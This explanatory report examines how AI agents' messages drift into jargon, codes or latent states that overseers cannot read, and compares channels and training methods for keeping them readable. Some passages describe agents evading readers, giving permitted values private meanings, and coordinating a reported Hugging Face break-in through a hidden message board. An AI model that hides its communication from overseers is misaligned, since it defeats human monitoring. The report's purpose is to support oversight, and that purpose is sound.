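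A harder case is a DeepSeek agent's sentence, "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles says that the meaning of its parts can be recovered, and demurrage is a real word for a charge on holding an asset. The agents had a currency, so the sentence may have described a plan to stop them from hoarding money. However, the meanings of the words don't show what the valve was supposed to control, and Fernández de Lis lists the sentence among those that the researchers could not decipher.

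Baronchelli's description fits these examples better than either label. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Messages in the last group are hard to translate because some of them may have had no definite meaning. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and was reminded of *Finnegans Wake*.

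The dispute matters for what a designer does next. If agents are shortening messages to save time, the designer can reduce the penalty for long messages or require agents to define new terms. Agents trying to avoid being read would look for a way around these measures. In either case, the overseer's immediate problem is that the messages are hard to understand. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, distinguished observability from understandability, since his company could see every message but could not follow many of them.

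Conventions that began innocently can also help agents do harm later. Baronchelli discusses how METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had developed conventions on a hidden message board for identifying themselves, sharing files and managing common resources. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what agents did, and some agents started signing their messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them. These conventions helped the agents organise the attack, though they didn't cause it. The words are plain English, but to understand the log, an investigator would also have to know who could issue a "VETO" and how the other agents responded to it.

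### Proposing a language and using one

An agent's proposal for a new language is poor evidence by itself of how often agents' messages drift, because other agents may never use the language. People have published hundreds of invented languages, and very few gained a community of speakers. An agent can produce a plausible alphabet and grammar in a single post because its training text contains many examples, and its owner may have asked it to. To show that a language was in use, researchers would need to find other agents writing in it later and responding correctly to messages in it. GlossoGen and Emergence World provide better evidence of drift because their agents used the expressions to get things done.

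### Predicting drift

GlossoGen and Emergence World both report that agents can develop shared expressions without being told to, and that these spread as agents use them. In both cases, the agents interacted repeatedly and could draw on earlier exchanges. Baronchelli expects conventions to form under those conditions, though nobody can predict the particular words.

Pressure for efficiency was essential in GlossoGen, but Emergence's agents developed jargon even though nobody rewarded them for short messages. The most likely explanation is that GlossoGen's agents replaced English, while Emergence's agents mostly kept English grammar and filled it with private terms. Repetition and memory may be enough to produce jargon, while a code like "@D8fB" also requires a penalty for length, a capable model and time to agree on the rules. No experiment has yet tested this directly, but one could do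 so by running Emergence World again with a penalty for every word.

A designer can reasonably expect jargon in any team that keeps its memory and works together for days. The risk is greater when strong models repeat one task under time pressure and review their own performance, which is also how many developers would try to make a team efficient. Checks on such a team need to start early, because in three of Emergence's worlds it took only days for reviewers to reach the point where they could no longer follow 40% or more of the messages. A review at the end of the month would have come too late. The person doing the checking should also change from time to time, because someone who reads the messages every day will learn the jargon and stop noticing it.

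## Choosing a message channel and counting the cost of readability

A designer who expects drift can choose the form of the agents' messages before work starts. That choice largely determines how much an overseer can read later. Agents can write in ordinary language, use a compressed code, fill in messages with a declared format, or pass each other the numbers inside their models, a method researchers call latent communication.

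The table shows how the warehouse agent might report its short delivery through each channel.

| Channel | The message | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Please hold the payment to this supplier because the delivery was two boxes short. | All of it |
| Compressed code | H2 | Nothing without the key |
| Structured message | {"action": "hold_payment", "reason": "short_delivery", "boxes_missing": 2} | All of it, as long as the names and values are plain words |
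| Latent communication | Long lists of numbers | Nothing without special tools |

The structured message is only eight characters shorter than the sentence. Its advantage is that a program can find every held payment in the log without interpreting English.

### The trade-off as a formula

A designer wants agents to do the task well, keep their messages cheap and stay close to human language. One way to combine these aims is to minimise a single total:

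total = task loss + α × message cost + β × distance from human language

Task loss measures how badly the team does, for example by the share of jobs it gets wrong. Message cost can be measured in tokens, seconds or money. The designer chooses the weights α and β, which set how much task performance to give up for lower message cost or more readable messages.

Distance from human language is the hardest part to measure. A program can score how unusual a message looks compared with ordinary English, but it would rate "cold read" as ordinary even where agents use the phrase in a private sense. Counting the messages an outside reader misunderstands is slower, but it measures more directly whether people can still read them.

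Suppose a team fails 5% of its jobs whichever way it writes. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Way of writing | Tokens per message | Messages an outside reader misunderstands |
|---|---|---|
| Long English | 150 | 2% |
| Short English | 90 | 2% |
| Abbreviations | 50 | 20% |
| Private code | 35 | 90% |

Each token adds 0.1 to the total, and failures and misunderstandings are measured in percentage points. If β is 0, the private code has the lowest total, at 5 + 3.5 = 8.5. If β is 0.1, the abbreviations have the lowest, at 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, compared with 17.5 for the code. If β is 0.5, short English has the lowest, at 5 + 9 + 1 = 15.

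Long English is never the best choice, because short English is just as readable and uses fewer tokens. Among the other three channels, the team can improve on one measure only by doing worse on another.

A weighted total can miss some points on the frontier. If outside readers misunderstood 75% of the abbreviated messages, the abbreviations would still be shorter than English and more readable than the code. But no choice of α and β would select them, because either English or the code would always have a lower total. A designer who wants such a compromise can instead set a limit, such as the shortest messages that readers misunderstand at most 80% of the time.

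A team that isn't yet on the frontier can become more readable without giving anything up. The same is true when several ways of writing work equally well and one of them is readable. In the game with four coloured shapes, for instance, all 24 codes earned a perfect score, so choosing one of the eight that a person could easily crack would not have lowered the score.

### What a short code gains

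*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary descriptions with invented ones in a referential game between models that can process both images and text. The sender and receiver saw the same ten images in different orders. In the natural condition, the sender described the target image in ordinary language. In the efficient condition, it was prompted to invent a concise language for the images. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

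With GPT-4o in both roles and descriptions of about ten characters, the receiver found the right flag 79% of the time in the natural condition and 89% in the efficient one. When the receiver wasn't told that the sender was using a code, its accuracy fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points on flags, at least as much as the code had gained, and by 30 to 40 points on pictures of simple geometric objects. A team would therefore need to give every member the key, including any agent that joins later.

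The code has an advantage only when messages are very short. GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions of flags reached 94% accuracy with a five-word limit and 97% with a 100-word limit, leaving a code little room to do better. If the agents can use five words, keeping their messages readable sacrifices very little accuracy on this task.

The codes were also closely tied to the images the agents saw. GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for ten images, so the model was mostly giving each image its own name. A team whose subject keeps changing would have to agree on a new dictionary each time. People can easily guess the meaning of some invented words, such as "Surfdog", which GPT-4o used when it was limited to one word to describe a photograph, but they would need a definition for others, such as "blorple".

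Fifteen people also played as receivers, without the dictionary. They chose correctly 85% of the time from natural descriptions and 43% from efficient ones (guessing would give 10%). But the natural descriptions had five words and the efficient ones had one, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the code rather than the missing words. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models can make their descriptions hard for outsiders to interpret when told to.

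### Shorter messages that stay readable

*EcoLANG* shows that shorter messages don't have to be less readable. Its method searches for good writing rules, such as using simple sentences, by having agents hold conversations under each rule. It scores each conversation on how well the agents fit their assigned personalities, how many tokens they use and how clearly they write. The method keeps the better half of the rules, and a language model combines and alters rules to replace the rest. The score is an example of the three-part total, but it measures clarity instead of distance from human language.

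The resulting rules shortened agents' posts by 20% and 25% in two simulations of social media, without reducing how well the agents matched real users' opinions. As the rules evolved, the messages also moved closer to ordinary human language. The agents had started out wordier than real users, so their messages could become both shorter and more like human language without trading one for the other.

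The saving on the whole simulation was much smaller, about 3% and 6% of all tokens. Most of the tokens were text that agents read, including their instructions and memories, and shorter posts reduced that only a little. Posts were slightly shorter with the writing rules alone than with the method's other component, a limit on the agents' vocabulary, added.

*When LLMs Develop Languages*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, went further by leaving readability out of the objective, in effect setting β to zero. Models invented symbolic codes for working through problems, tested them on questions with known answers, and kept and modified those that gave correct answers in few tokens. The authors write in their summary that the languages were made "without caring about human readability".

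The overall saving in tokens was three- to sixfold, but it varied with the task. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B used 257 tokens per problem instead of 878, and its accuracy barely changed, from 87.2% to 86.8%. On harder competition problems, it used 2,361 tokens instead of 4,234, and its accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.7%. These are tokens that models write while solving a problem, so the figures don't show how much a team of agents would save on messages to each other.

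The paper also proves a lower limit on length. To identify one of 1,024 equally likely answers with certainty, a message must carry 10 bits. If each token can carry at most 2 bits about the answer, the message needs at least five tokens on average. A code can therefore shorten messages only by removing words that carry no useful information or by putting more information into each token. The first method makes a message easier to read, up to a point, but the second usually makes it harder.

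Every code comes with a card of 500 to 2,000 tokens that lists its symbols, grammar and rules, and models read this card before using the code. On one set of general knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B wrote 180 fewer tokens per question but had to read at least 500 more. That can still be worthwhile, because models read faster than they write and a system can store the processed card for reuse. The cards also give an overseer a written key, which the agents in GlossoGen and Emergence World did not provide.

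Codes don't always transfer well between models. When Qwen3-8B used codes that the smaller Qwen3-4B had invented, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 47.7% to 42.1%. Larger models using codes from Qwen3-8B mostly kept the accuracy they had in ordinary language. A company that runs several models would have to test each pairing, and repeat the tests whenever it replaced a model.

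### Structured messages

The agents in a structured system share a format that a person or another program can look up. In 2024, Marro and colleagues proposed Agora, a protocol that lets agents write such formats themselves. Agents use ordinary language for rare requests. When a request keeps coming up, they negotiate a written document that describes how to make it, and ordinary programs can then handle the messages without calling a language model. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem Agora addressed as a three-way trade-off in which no single kind of message is at once efficient, usable by many systems and suitable for many tasks.

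Agora's documents are in ordinary language, so a person can use them to understand even very terse messages. This is better than letting agents develop abbreviations gradually, because the agents have to write down what their messages mean before they start using them.

Current protocols differ in how much they fix in advance. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) compares two of them. In A2A, which originated at Google, one agent delegates a task to another. A2A defines a set of task states, such as "input-required", and gives each agent a card with fixed fields. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) leaves tasks and workflows out of its core format and lets agents define them in their messages. An overseer could list every task waiting for input in an A2A system, but might have to read the conversations to find those tasks in an NLIP system.

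The same comparison suggests that A2A's extra structure suits long-running work that needs close oversight, while NLIP suits frequent, quick exchanges. It measures only the time to create a message, connect and send it, not the time language models spend writing it. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026), which also benchmarks the two protocols, argues that messaging delays matter most when a request passes through several agents.

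A fixed format doesn't guarantee readable contents. In the warehouse, an agent could send {"action": "hold_payment", "reason": "clean null"}. A program would accept the message because the reason field contains text, as the format requires, but the overseer wouldn't know why the agent held the payment. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) finds that most agent protocols implement only two of the three layers that communication depends on, and argues that robust systems need all three.

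The designer could allow only certain reasons, such as "short_delivery" or "damaged_goods". This would keep out private jargon, but an agent could not report that an invoice looked forged if nobody had included that reason. Agents could also give the permitted values private meanings, for instance by reporting 99 missing boxes to mean that the other agent should check the whole account. A free-text field would let agents report unusual cases, and an overseer could concentrate on reading that field.

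Structure doesn't necessarily make messages shorter either. In one of the social media simulations, posts in KQML, an agent language from the 1990s, used about 15% more tokens than ordinary ones. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) reduced token use by restricting what agents could share, rather than just changing the format. Its agents passed on only their actions and the current state of the work. On most benchmarks, they did as well as or better than agents that debated their answers, with 19% to 23% of the tokens. Debate uses many tokens, so the reduction compared with a well-run team would probably be smaller. A log of these messages would record what each agent did but would often omit its reasons.

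*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that agents should generally send state and intentions that another machine can act on, instead of imitating human conversation. This is compatible with readability if a person can read the state too. A shared codebook can make even very compact messages fairly easy to check. In *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agents communicating over a wireless link used a codebook of only 22 to 28 entries. They sent 79 tokens of 5 bits each per episode instead of 476 tokens of 18 bits each, or about 22 times fewer bits. An overseer could learn 28 entries in an afternoon. Transmission errors, however, can still hurt the agents' performance.

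### Passing internal states

In latent communication, agents share a model's internal data instead of written messages. When a language model reads text, each of its layers computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. The model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant to the next one, and the values to take information from them. It stores both in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to process the text again. In most of the systems described here, one agent passes this cache to another. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, lists nine methods that do this.

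Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS around this idea. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn:

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds the output of its last layer back in as its next input, and repeats this up to 80 times.
2. The system takes the planner's cache from every layer, including the results of those steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
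3. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn.
4. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer in words.

Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model when agents worked in sequence, a figure that includes the benefit of having a team at all. Compared with a team of the same design that exchanged text, the gain was 2.8%, or 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser instead. In some tests the text team was more accurate. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the text teams and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

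LatentMAS needs no extra training, but its agents run on copies of the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models by training a small network to translate one model's cache for another. Both models read the same question, then the network adds the translated cache to the receiver's own. A gate in each layer can block the addition where it doesn't help. This method was about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than having the first model write an analysis for the second, and on average 2.5 times as fast.

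One pair of very small models took 1,596 milliseconds per question when communicating through text and 445 when communicating through caches. With text, the first model spent 1,312 milliseconds writing about 80 tokens of analysis, which it didn't have to write with caches.

Newer systems are making it easier for models to share caches. The translating network in Cache-to-Cache could take up 956 megabytes and required both models to have the same text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, reduced it to 13 megabytes in one early test. Their version also sends only what the receiver doesn't already have, which was 8.5 times as fast as sending text when the two models had read different things. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and blends two models' caches in fixed proportions, as long as the caches have the same shape.

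A log of a LatentMAS run would contain the question, each agent's instructions and the solver's final answer. If the developers saved the caches, it would also contain very large arrays of numbers. An overseer could see that the critic had passed something to the refiner, but not whether the critic had objected to the plan. Researchers have tools for decoding internal states, but an overseer who used them would depend on the decoder being right.

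### Whether the hidden message matters

The gains from latent communication don't prove that agents are telling each other anything useful. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. If the contents matter, the wrong cache should make the receiver's answers worse.

A first test showed that LatentMAS can carry information between agents. The sender saw four made-up facts, such as which of four nonsense names went with the word "zevrlel", and the receiver had to answer a question it couldn't answer without them. With the model Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's facts had nothing to do with the question, the receiver was right 23% to 25% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the cache from another question, it was right only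 about 11% of the time, because it often followed the wrong set of facts.

On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the cache's contents hardly mattered. Qwen3-8B solved 93.68% of school mathematics problems whether it received the right cache or the wrong one. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, any difference between the right and wrong caches was smaller than the 2.8 points that LatentMAS had reportedly gained over text. A second model family also showed no advantage for the right cache, but its results were too uncertain to rule out a 2.8-point advantage.

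On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4, so most of the benefit came from having some normal cache, whichever question it came from. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) similarly argues that a team's score can't show what a latent message contributed. It recommends also comparing the message with one the receiver generates for itself with the same amount of computation.

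Two other systems did less well when the receiver needed the facts. Cheng and colleagues could detect no facts passed on by the released version of Cache-to-Cache, and KVComm passed on only a little information. They tested one configuration of each, so other versions might do better.

These results weaken the case for giving up readable messages to gain accuracy. An unreadable message adds little if the receiver doesn't need the sender's information, and text may work just as well if it does. Putting the facts into the receiver's prompt also gave 500 correct answers out of 500 with Qwen3-8B, and with one other model it did better than the cache. Cheng and colleagues included this test only to check that the questions were answerable, so it isn't a full comparison between text and latent messages. Speed is a stronger argument for latent communication than accuracy.

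### The channels in one test

Mou and colleagues compared all four channels using a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Three agents answered each question, read one another's responses and answered again. The table shows averages over eight sets of questions. The agents in the last three rows had additional training on similar discussions.

| Channel | Tokens per question | Seconds per question | Accuracy |
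|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 1,248 | 13.2 | 49.5% |
| Structured language | 1,718 | 18.2 | 49.9% |
| EcoLANG | 960 | 10.0 | 48.8% |
| Ordinary language, trained | 505 | 5.5 | 58.4% |
| Latent, trained | 57 | 0.7 | 56.2% |
| Text and latent, trained | 72 | 1.5 | 57.8% |

Comparing the first row with the latent one would exaggerate the disadvantages of readable messages, because training alone shortened ordinary messages from 1,248 tokens to 505 and made the agents more accurate. Among the trained teams, the one that wrote everything in words was slightly more accurate than the others but took nearly eight times as long as the latent team.

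The last row is HyLaT, the researchers' own system. Each agent puts its reasoning into six lists of numbers and states its conclusion in words. An overseer can see each agent's answer and when it changed, but not why. HyLaT agents can also work with agents that only use text, which purely latent agents can't do. The design may be a good compromise for some jobs, but it hides the reasoning an investigator would most want to read after a mistake. Mou and colleagues tested only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones would show the same pattern.

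### What readability costs in money

Suppose 1,000 agents each write 200 messages of 150 tokens, and a model provider charges $40 per million tokens written. The agents write 30 million tokens, which cost $1,200. With a code four times shorter, they would write 7.5 million tokens for $300. Readability therefore costs $900, excluding any cost of reading or translating messages.

Including the cost of reading can raise or lower this figure. If ten other agents read every message, at $4 per million tokens, the plain messages cost another $1,200 and the coded ones another $300, which brings the total cost of readability to $1,800. But agents also need a key to use the code. If each agent reads a 1,000-token key before every message it writes, that adds 200 million tokens, or $800, to the cost of the code. Storing the processed key would reduce this cost, and agents trained on the code might not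 need the key.

People's time is much more expensive. Suppose an overseer earns $60 an hour and needs one extra minute to understand each coded message. Each message checked then costs an extra $1, so the original $900 saving would cover 900 messages, fewer than one in 200 of those sent. A company that expects to check more than that would do better to pay for plain language, unless a cheap and reliable program can translate the messages.

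### When speed or accuracy matters more

For some teams, delay matters more than the price of tokens. If ten agents had to respond one after another, and each exchange took as long as in the Cache-to-Cache example, they would need about 16 seconds with text and 4.5 seconds with caches. The difference wouldn't matter for agents working overnight on a proof, but it could matter a great deal for robots trying to avoid a collision or a customer waiting on the phone.

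Accuracy can also matter more than the cost of messages. Suppose the team makes 200,000 decisions and each mistake costs $10. Improving accuracy by one percentage point would then save $20,000, far more than the $900 saved on tokens. Before choosing a channel for its accuracy, a designer should check that the improvement comes from the channel and that longer messages or better training wouldn't achieve the same. Readable messages could also justify their extra $900 cost. If reading them allowed an overseer to prevent just 100 of those mistakes, that would save $1,000.

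A team of agents can use different channels for different messages. Two warehouse robots could exchange their positions in a compact code many times a second, because the positions are easy to check against a camera. An agent that puts suppliers' payments on hold sends far fewer messages, and a supplier may want to know why, so that agent should write in plain words.

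## Training and mixing agents so that messages stay readable

An agent that starts out reporting short deliveries in plain words may stop doing so if its developer trains it further and rewards only correct payments. Training will strengthen whatever wording earns the reward, as it did with Facebook's negotiation bots. A developer can resist this drift by keeping the agent's wording close to human text, tying its messages to things it has observed, limiting how much a message carries, or changing whom the agent talks to. Most experiments on these methods used small networks, so they are better evidence of how the methods work than of how much drift the methods would prevent in a team of current LLM agents.

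### Anchoring messages to human language

The most direct method adds a term to the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = task loss + λ × departure from human language

This resembles the three-part total used to choose a channel, but here it is used to train the agents. The weight λ sets how strongly training keeps the agents close to human language. Lewis and colleagues had no explicit λ, but they made one update on human dialogues after every four updates for reward, which served the same purpose.

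A developer can also measure how far an agent departs from a reference model, usually a copy of the agent from before the new training. Suppose the reference model, in the warehouse agent's place, would write "H2" once in 1,024 messages and plain English the rest of the time. An agent that always writes "H2" departs from the model by log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If training subtracts 0.1 points of reward for each bit, switching entirely to the code lowers the reward by 1 point.

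The best strategy under this kind of penalty starts from the reference model's odds of using the code and doubles them for every 0.1 of extra reward. The table shows how often the agent would then write "H2".

| Extra reward for using the code | Share of messages in code |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% |
| 0.5 points | 3% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 2 points | 99.9% |

So the penalty discourages drift but doesn't forbid it. A developer who tests the team while the code is worth half a point would see almost nothing wrong, and a modest increase in the pressure to be brief could then change nearly every message. Raising λ would prevent this but would also discourage any unusual message, including a useful one about a forged invoice.

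The penalty also measures how likely a message's wording is, not whether the message is true. In Lee, Cho and Kiela's *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), one network translated French into English, another translated that English into German, and the reward depended on the German. The English drifted. A penalty from a language model helped keep the English grammatical, but the networks conveyed the intended meaning best when the researchers also tied the English to pictures.

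There is some evidence that anchoring works for language models trained together. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a game in which crewmates try to find an impostor among them. They rewarded messages that moved the other crewmates' beliefs towards the real impostor, and penalised departures from the original model's language. The agents accused suspects and offered evidence in natural language, and they won about twice as often as agents given standard reinforcement learning. The doubling reflects the whole method, not the penalty alone. The method would also reward false evidence against the real impostor as much as true evidence.

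Without an anchor, it is hard to tell from the usual measurements whether trained agents have drifted. For instance, training shortened the messages of Mou and colleagues' agents, but the researchers measured tokens, seconds and correct answers, none of which would reveal a term that only the agents understood.

### Borrowing sentences from a language model

Agents trained from scratch have no English to preserve, so a developer has to supply some. LangGround, which Huao Li and colleagues published in 2024, gets it from LLM agents that play the same game in words. Their play produces a set of examples, each pairing a situation and an action with a sentence. A standard program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The small networks then learn the game, and their messages are lists of numbers too. The combined loss is:

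loss = task loss + λ × (1 − similarity between the message and the example sentence)

Similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds nothing to the loss. A person reads a message by looking for the example sentence closest to it.

Li and colleagues found that this maintained the agents' task performance and made useful communication appear sooner. The agents could also work with unfamiliar teammates and describe situations that the examples hadn't covered. This is better than the trade-off between reward and readability would suggest, probably because networks that begin with random signals gain a lot from being given sensible ones.

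The translations can be readable but inaccurate. Every list of numbers has some closest sentence, so a person always gets fluent English, even when the message carries something that no example expresses. An agent could also convey information through small differences between two messages that both translate as "I see the target ahead".

### Tokens that work like a map

A message can be tied to what the sender observed instead of to a sentence. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), Lin and colleagues had each agent compress its observation so that a decoder could rebuild it, then broadcast the compressed version. The agents learnt to interpret one another's messages and performed well. An overseer with the decoder could see roughly what the sender observed, but not what it planned to do.

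In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) wanted people to be able to use the agents' signals. They limited each message to one of a small set of learned tokens called prototypes. Each prototype is a point in a space, and the distance between two prototypes can reflect how close they are in meaning. They compared prototypes with one-hot tokens, which are all equally far apart, so the distance between them carries no information about meaning.

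In one task, a parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child, who can signal its location. The trained agents used nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid. Prototypes that were close together tended to stand for nearby patches, and the distance between two prototypes accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between the locations they stood for. Someone who had learnt what one prototype meant could therefore make a reasonable guess about the one beside it.

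Karten and colleagues then replaced one agent with a person. After exclusions, 76 people played 20 trials as the parent and 20 as the child, without being told what any token meant. Half saw the prototypes laid out on the screen like a map, and the other half saw the same layout with the meanings shuffled. Teams using prototypes averaged 12.74 steps to find the child, compared with 13.64 for the others.

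The benefit was clear only when the person played the child, with averages of 13.09 and 14.54. When the person played the parent, the difference wasn't statistically significant. A person playing the child chose a token and then watched a replay of where the parent went, which is a good way to learn a map. A person playing the parent had to rely on one fixed token throughout a trial. An overseer reading a log is more like the parent, so the experiment supports monitoring less than its overall result suggests.

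Agents did slightly worse with prototypes than with unrestricted lists of numbers. In a harder game, where up to ten cars that can't see one another cross a junction, using prototypes lowered the success rate from 99.7% to 95.9% and made training take about 37% longer. In an easier version, agents reached 99.3% with either kind of message, but they again took longer to learn with prototypes.

The junction also made the tokens harder to interpret. One prototype could stand for several places, and cars sent the same token whether they were about to move or brake. The agents made up for this with their memory and shared habits. A person reading only the token would know roughly where a car might be, but not what it would do next.

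### Words built from sensor readings

The Brussels and Namur study, published in *Computational Linguistics*, goes further because its agents keep a written definition of every word they invent. 张 reports that the method is meant for machines such as self-driving cars and industrial sensors, and that even two sensors of the same type can give different readings. The study also covered pictures of birds and faces.

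Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, had set out what appears to be an earlier version of the method. Ten agents start with no words. In each game, two of them see the same three to ten objects, and one has to draw the other's attention to a particular object:

1. The speaker looks for a word that fits the target better than it fits anything else in view. If it has none, it makes one up.
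2. The listener points to the object that best fits its own definition of the word, or signals that it doesn't know the word.
3. The speaker shows the listener the right object if the listener got it wrong.
4. Both agents raise the word's score after a success and lower it after a failure. After a success, they also lower the scores of rival words, and they adjust their definitions to include the new example.

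For every sensor, a definition holds a typical value, a spread and a weight for how much that sensor matters. The fit between a word and an object is a weighted average, over the sensors, of:

e^(−|reading − typical value| ÷ spread)

One word from the wine data, "zapose", depends only on residual sugar, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a spread of 1.39. A wine with 12.34 grams scores 1, one with 13.73 grams (one spread away) scores 0.37, and one with 20 grams scores about 0.004. A person can look this up and conclude that "zapose" means medium sweet.

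After a million games, agents found the right object more than 99.5% of the time on each of three datasets, using about 50 words. The definitions were clear only when the measurements they used were clear. The word "bogezi", from a set of credit card transactions, also depended on one number, but that number mixed other quantities statistically and had no plain meaning, so an overseer could read the definition and still not know what kind of payment the agents were talking about.

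Botoko Ekila and colleagues also made the agents' sensors give conflicting readings. The last column shows how often the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

| Sensors, in the test with images | Right object | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| Badly calibrated | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Very noisy | 87.0% | 46.6% |
| Random half of the sensors for each agent | 85.6% | 59.0% |

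The agents in the second row communicate successfully, but each defines its words by its own faulty sensor readings. If one agent's sugar sensor read 5 grams too high, the agent would give 17.34 as the typical value of "zapose" and still understand its partners perfectly. A person who trusted that definition would pick out the wrong wines. People can trace the words to the sensors, but someone still has to check that the sensors are accurate.

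Agents with different sensors succeeded more often than they agreed on a word. An overseer would need to know several words for the same thing, and possibly several definitions of each word. A developer could avoid part of this problem by choosing the words. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) supplied the labels, and the agents had to work out the meanings from examples and agree on them.

These vocabularies also can't express a plan or a reason, because an agent says only one word to pick out one object. The method would suit two robots sorting parts far better than the agent that has to explain why it held a supplier's payment.

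### Limiting what a message carries

A simpler language might seem to be a more readable one. The information bottleneck is a way of making messages simple without making them useless. Training minimises:

information about the sender's situation − k × information about what the receiver needs

A larger k makes the agents keep more detail. Suppose a delivery is equally likely to be short by any number of boxes from one to eight, and the paying agent only needs to know whether more than four are missing. Both quantities are in bits.

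| What the message gives | About the shortage | About what the receiver needs | Total when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether more than four are missing | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether the number is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the lowest total, so the agents learn to report only that distinction. The bottleneck removes unused detail, which leaves an overseer fewer meanings to learn.

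But the calculation limits only how many distinctions the agents make, so the result is the same whether their two messages are "many" and "few" or "Q7" and "Q8". It may also remove information that the overseer wanted. An auditor looking for theft might need the exact number of missing boxes, even though the paying agent doesn't.

Compression may lead to categories people recognise, because human vocabularies seem to strike a similar balance. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues trained networks on a combination of reward, information for the listener and simplicity. In a colour game, the networks' words divided up the colours much as human languages do. The University of Gothenburg's *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans* describes another colour game, in which agents that learnt only by playing the game developed languages that were too complex. Agents that also learnt from earlier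 generations ended up with colour systems like human ones, without ever having seen one. Both results concern colours, which people already categorise in broadly similar ways. Agents discussing the state of a software project have no such standard to match.

Training can also limit how often agents send messages. Karten and colleagues gave the cars at the junction a message budget and penalised them for straying from it. Cars that spoke about 26% of the time still succeeded in 93.1% of runs, compared with 95.9% for cars that spoke all the time. The cars that spoke less tended to announce themselves on arrival and then speak only at key points, because the others remembered what they had heard. A person would therefore have to read the log from the beginning to understand the long silences.

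In another experiment, a person drove one of the cars, and the right amount of communication reduced the driver's mental effort and improved the team's results. But the drivers never read the agents' tokens, because a program converted them into warning triangles on the cells where another car might be. The experiment supports sending people fewer warnings, which can inform the design of an overseer's screen, but it provides little evidence about whether terse messages are easier to understand.

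### Why agents need more than one partner

Two agents that train only with each other can develop a language that neither fully speaks. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (since retitled *From Grunts to Lexicons*), Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to forage on a 5 × 5 grid. Each agent could see the value of one of two items, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same time. At every step, each could send one of four symbols to the other.

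The table shows how often agents succeeded with their training partners and with exact copies of themselves. Similarity is the share of symbols that two agents had in common in the same situation.

| Training | With partners | With a copy of itself | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents that also played their own copies | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

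In the pair, A learnt to understand B's symbols and B learnt to understand A's, but nothing required the two sets to match. Their similarity was 0.22, no higher than two agents would reach by picking at random from four equally likely symbols. A copy of A receives A's symbols, which A has had to send but never had to understand.

Adding a third agent pushes all three towards one language, because each has to understand the other two, and that is easiest if those two use the same symbols. Adding the third agent lowers success with partners by about one percentage point, and playing against copies lowers it by about two.

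Larger groups of agents don't always converge on one language. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues cite earlier work in which languages became less alike as the group grew, because listeners learnt each speaker's habits. They suspect this happened because messages in those experiments went only one way and the agents were trained centrally. A developer who wants one language should therefore measure how similar the agents' languages are rather than infer it from the number of agents.

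The language agents develop also depends on which agents talk to each other. In one ring of 15 agents, each agent trained only with its two neighbours. When the agents also played with copies of themselves, they could still communicate with agents they had never met, but less well the further away those agents were. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found a similar chain of dialects between neighbouring communities. When two communities of equal size had enough contact, they could develop a new shared language simpler than either original. When one community was larger, its language replaced the other's.

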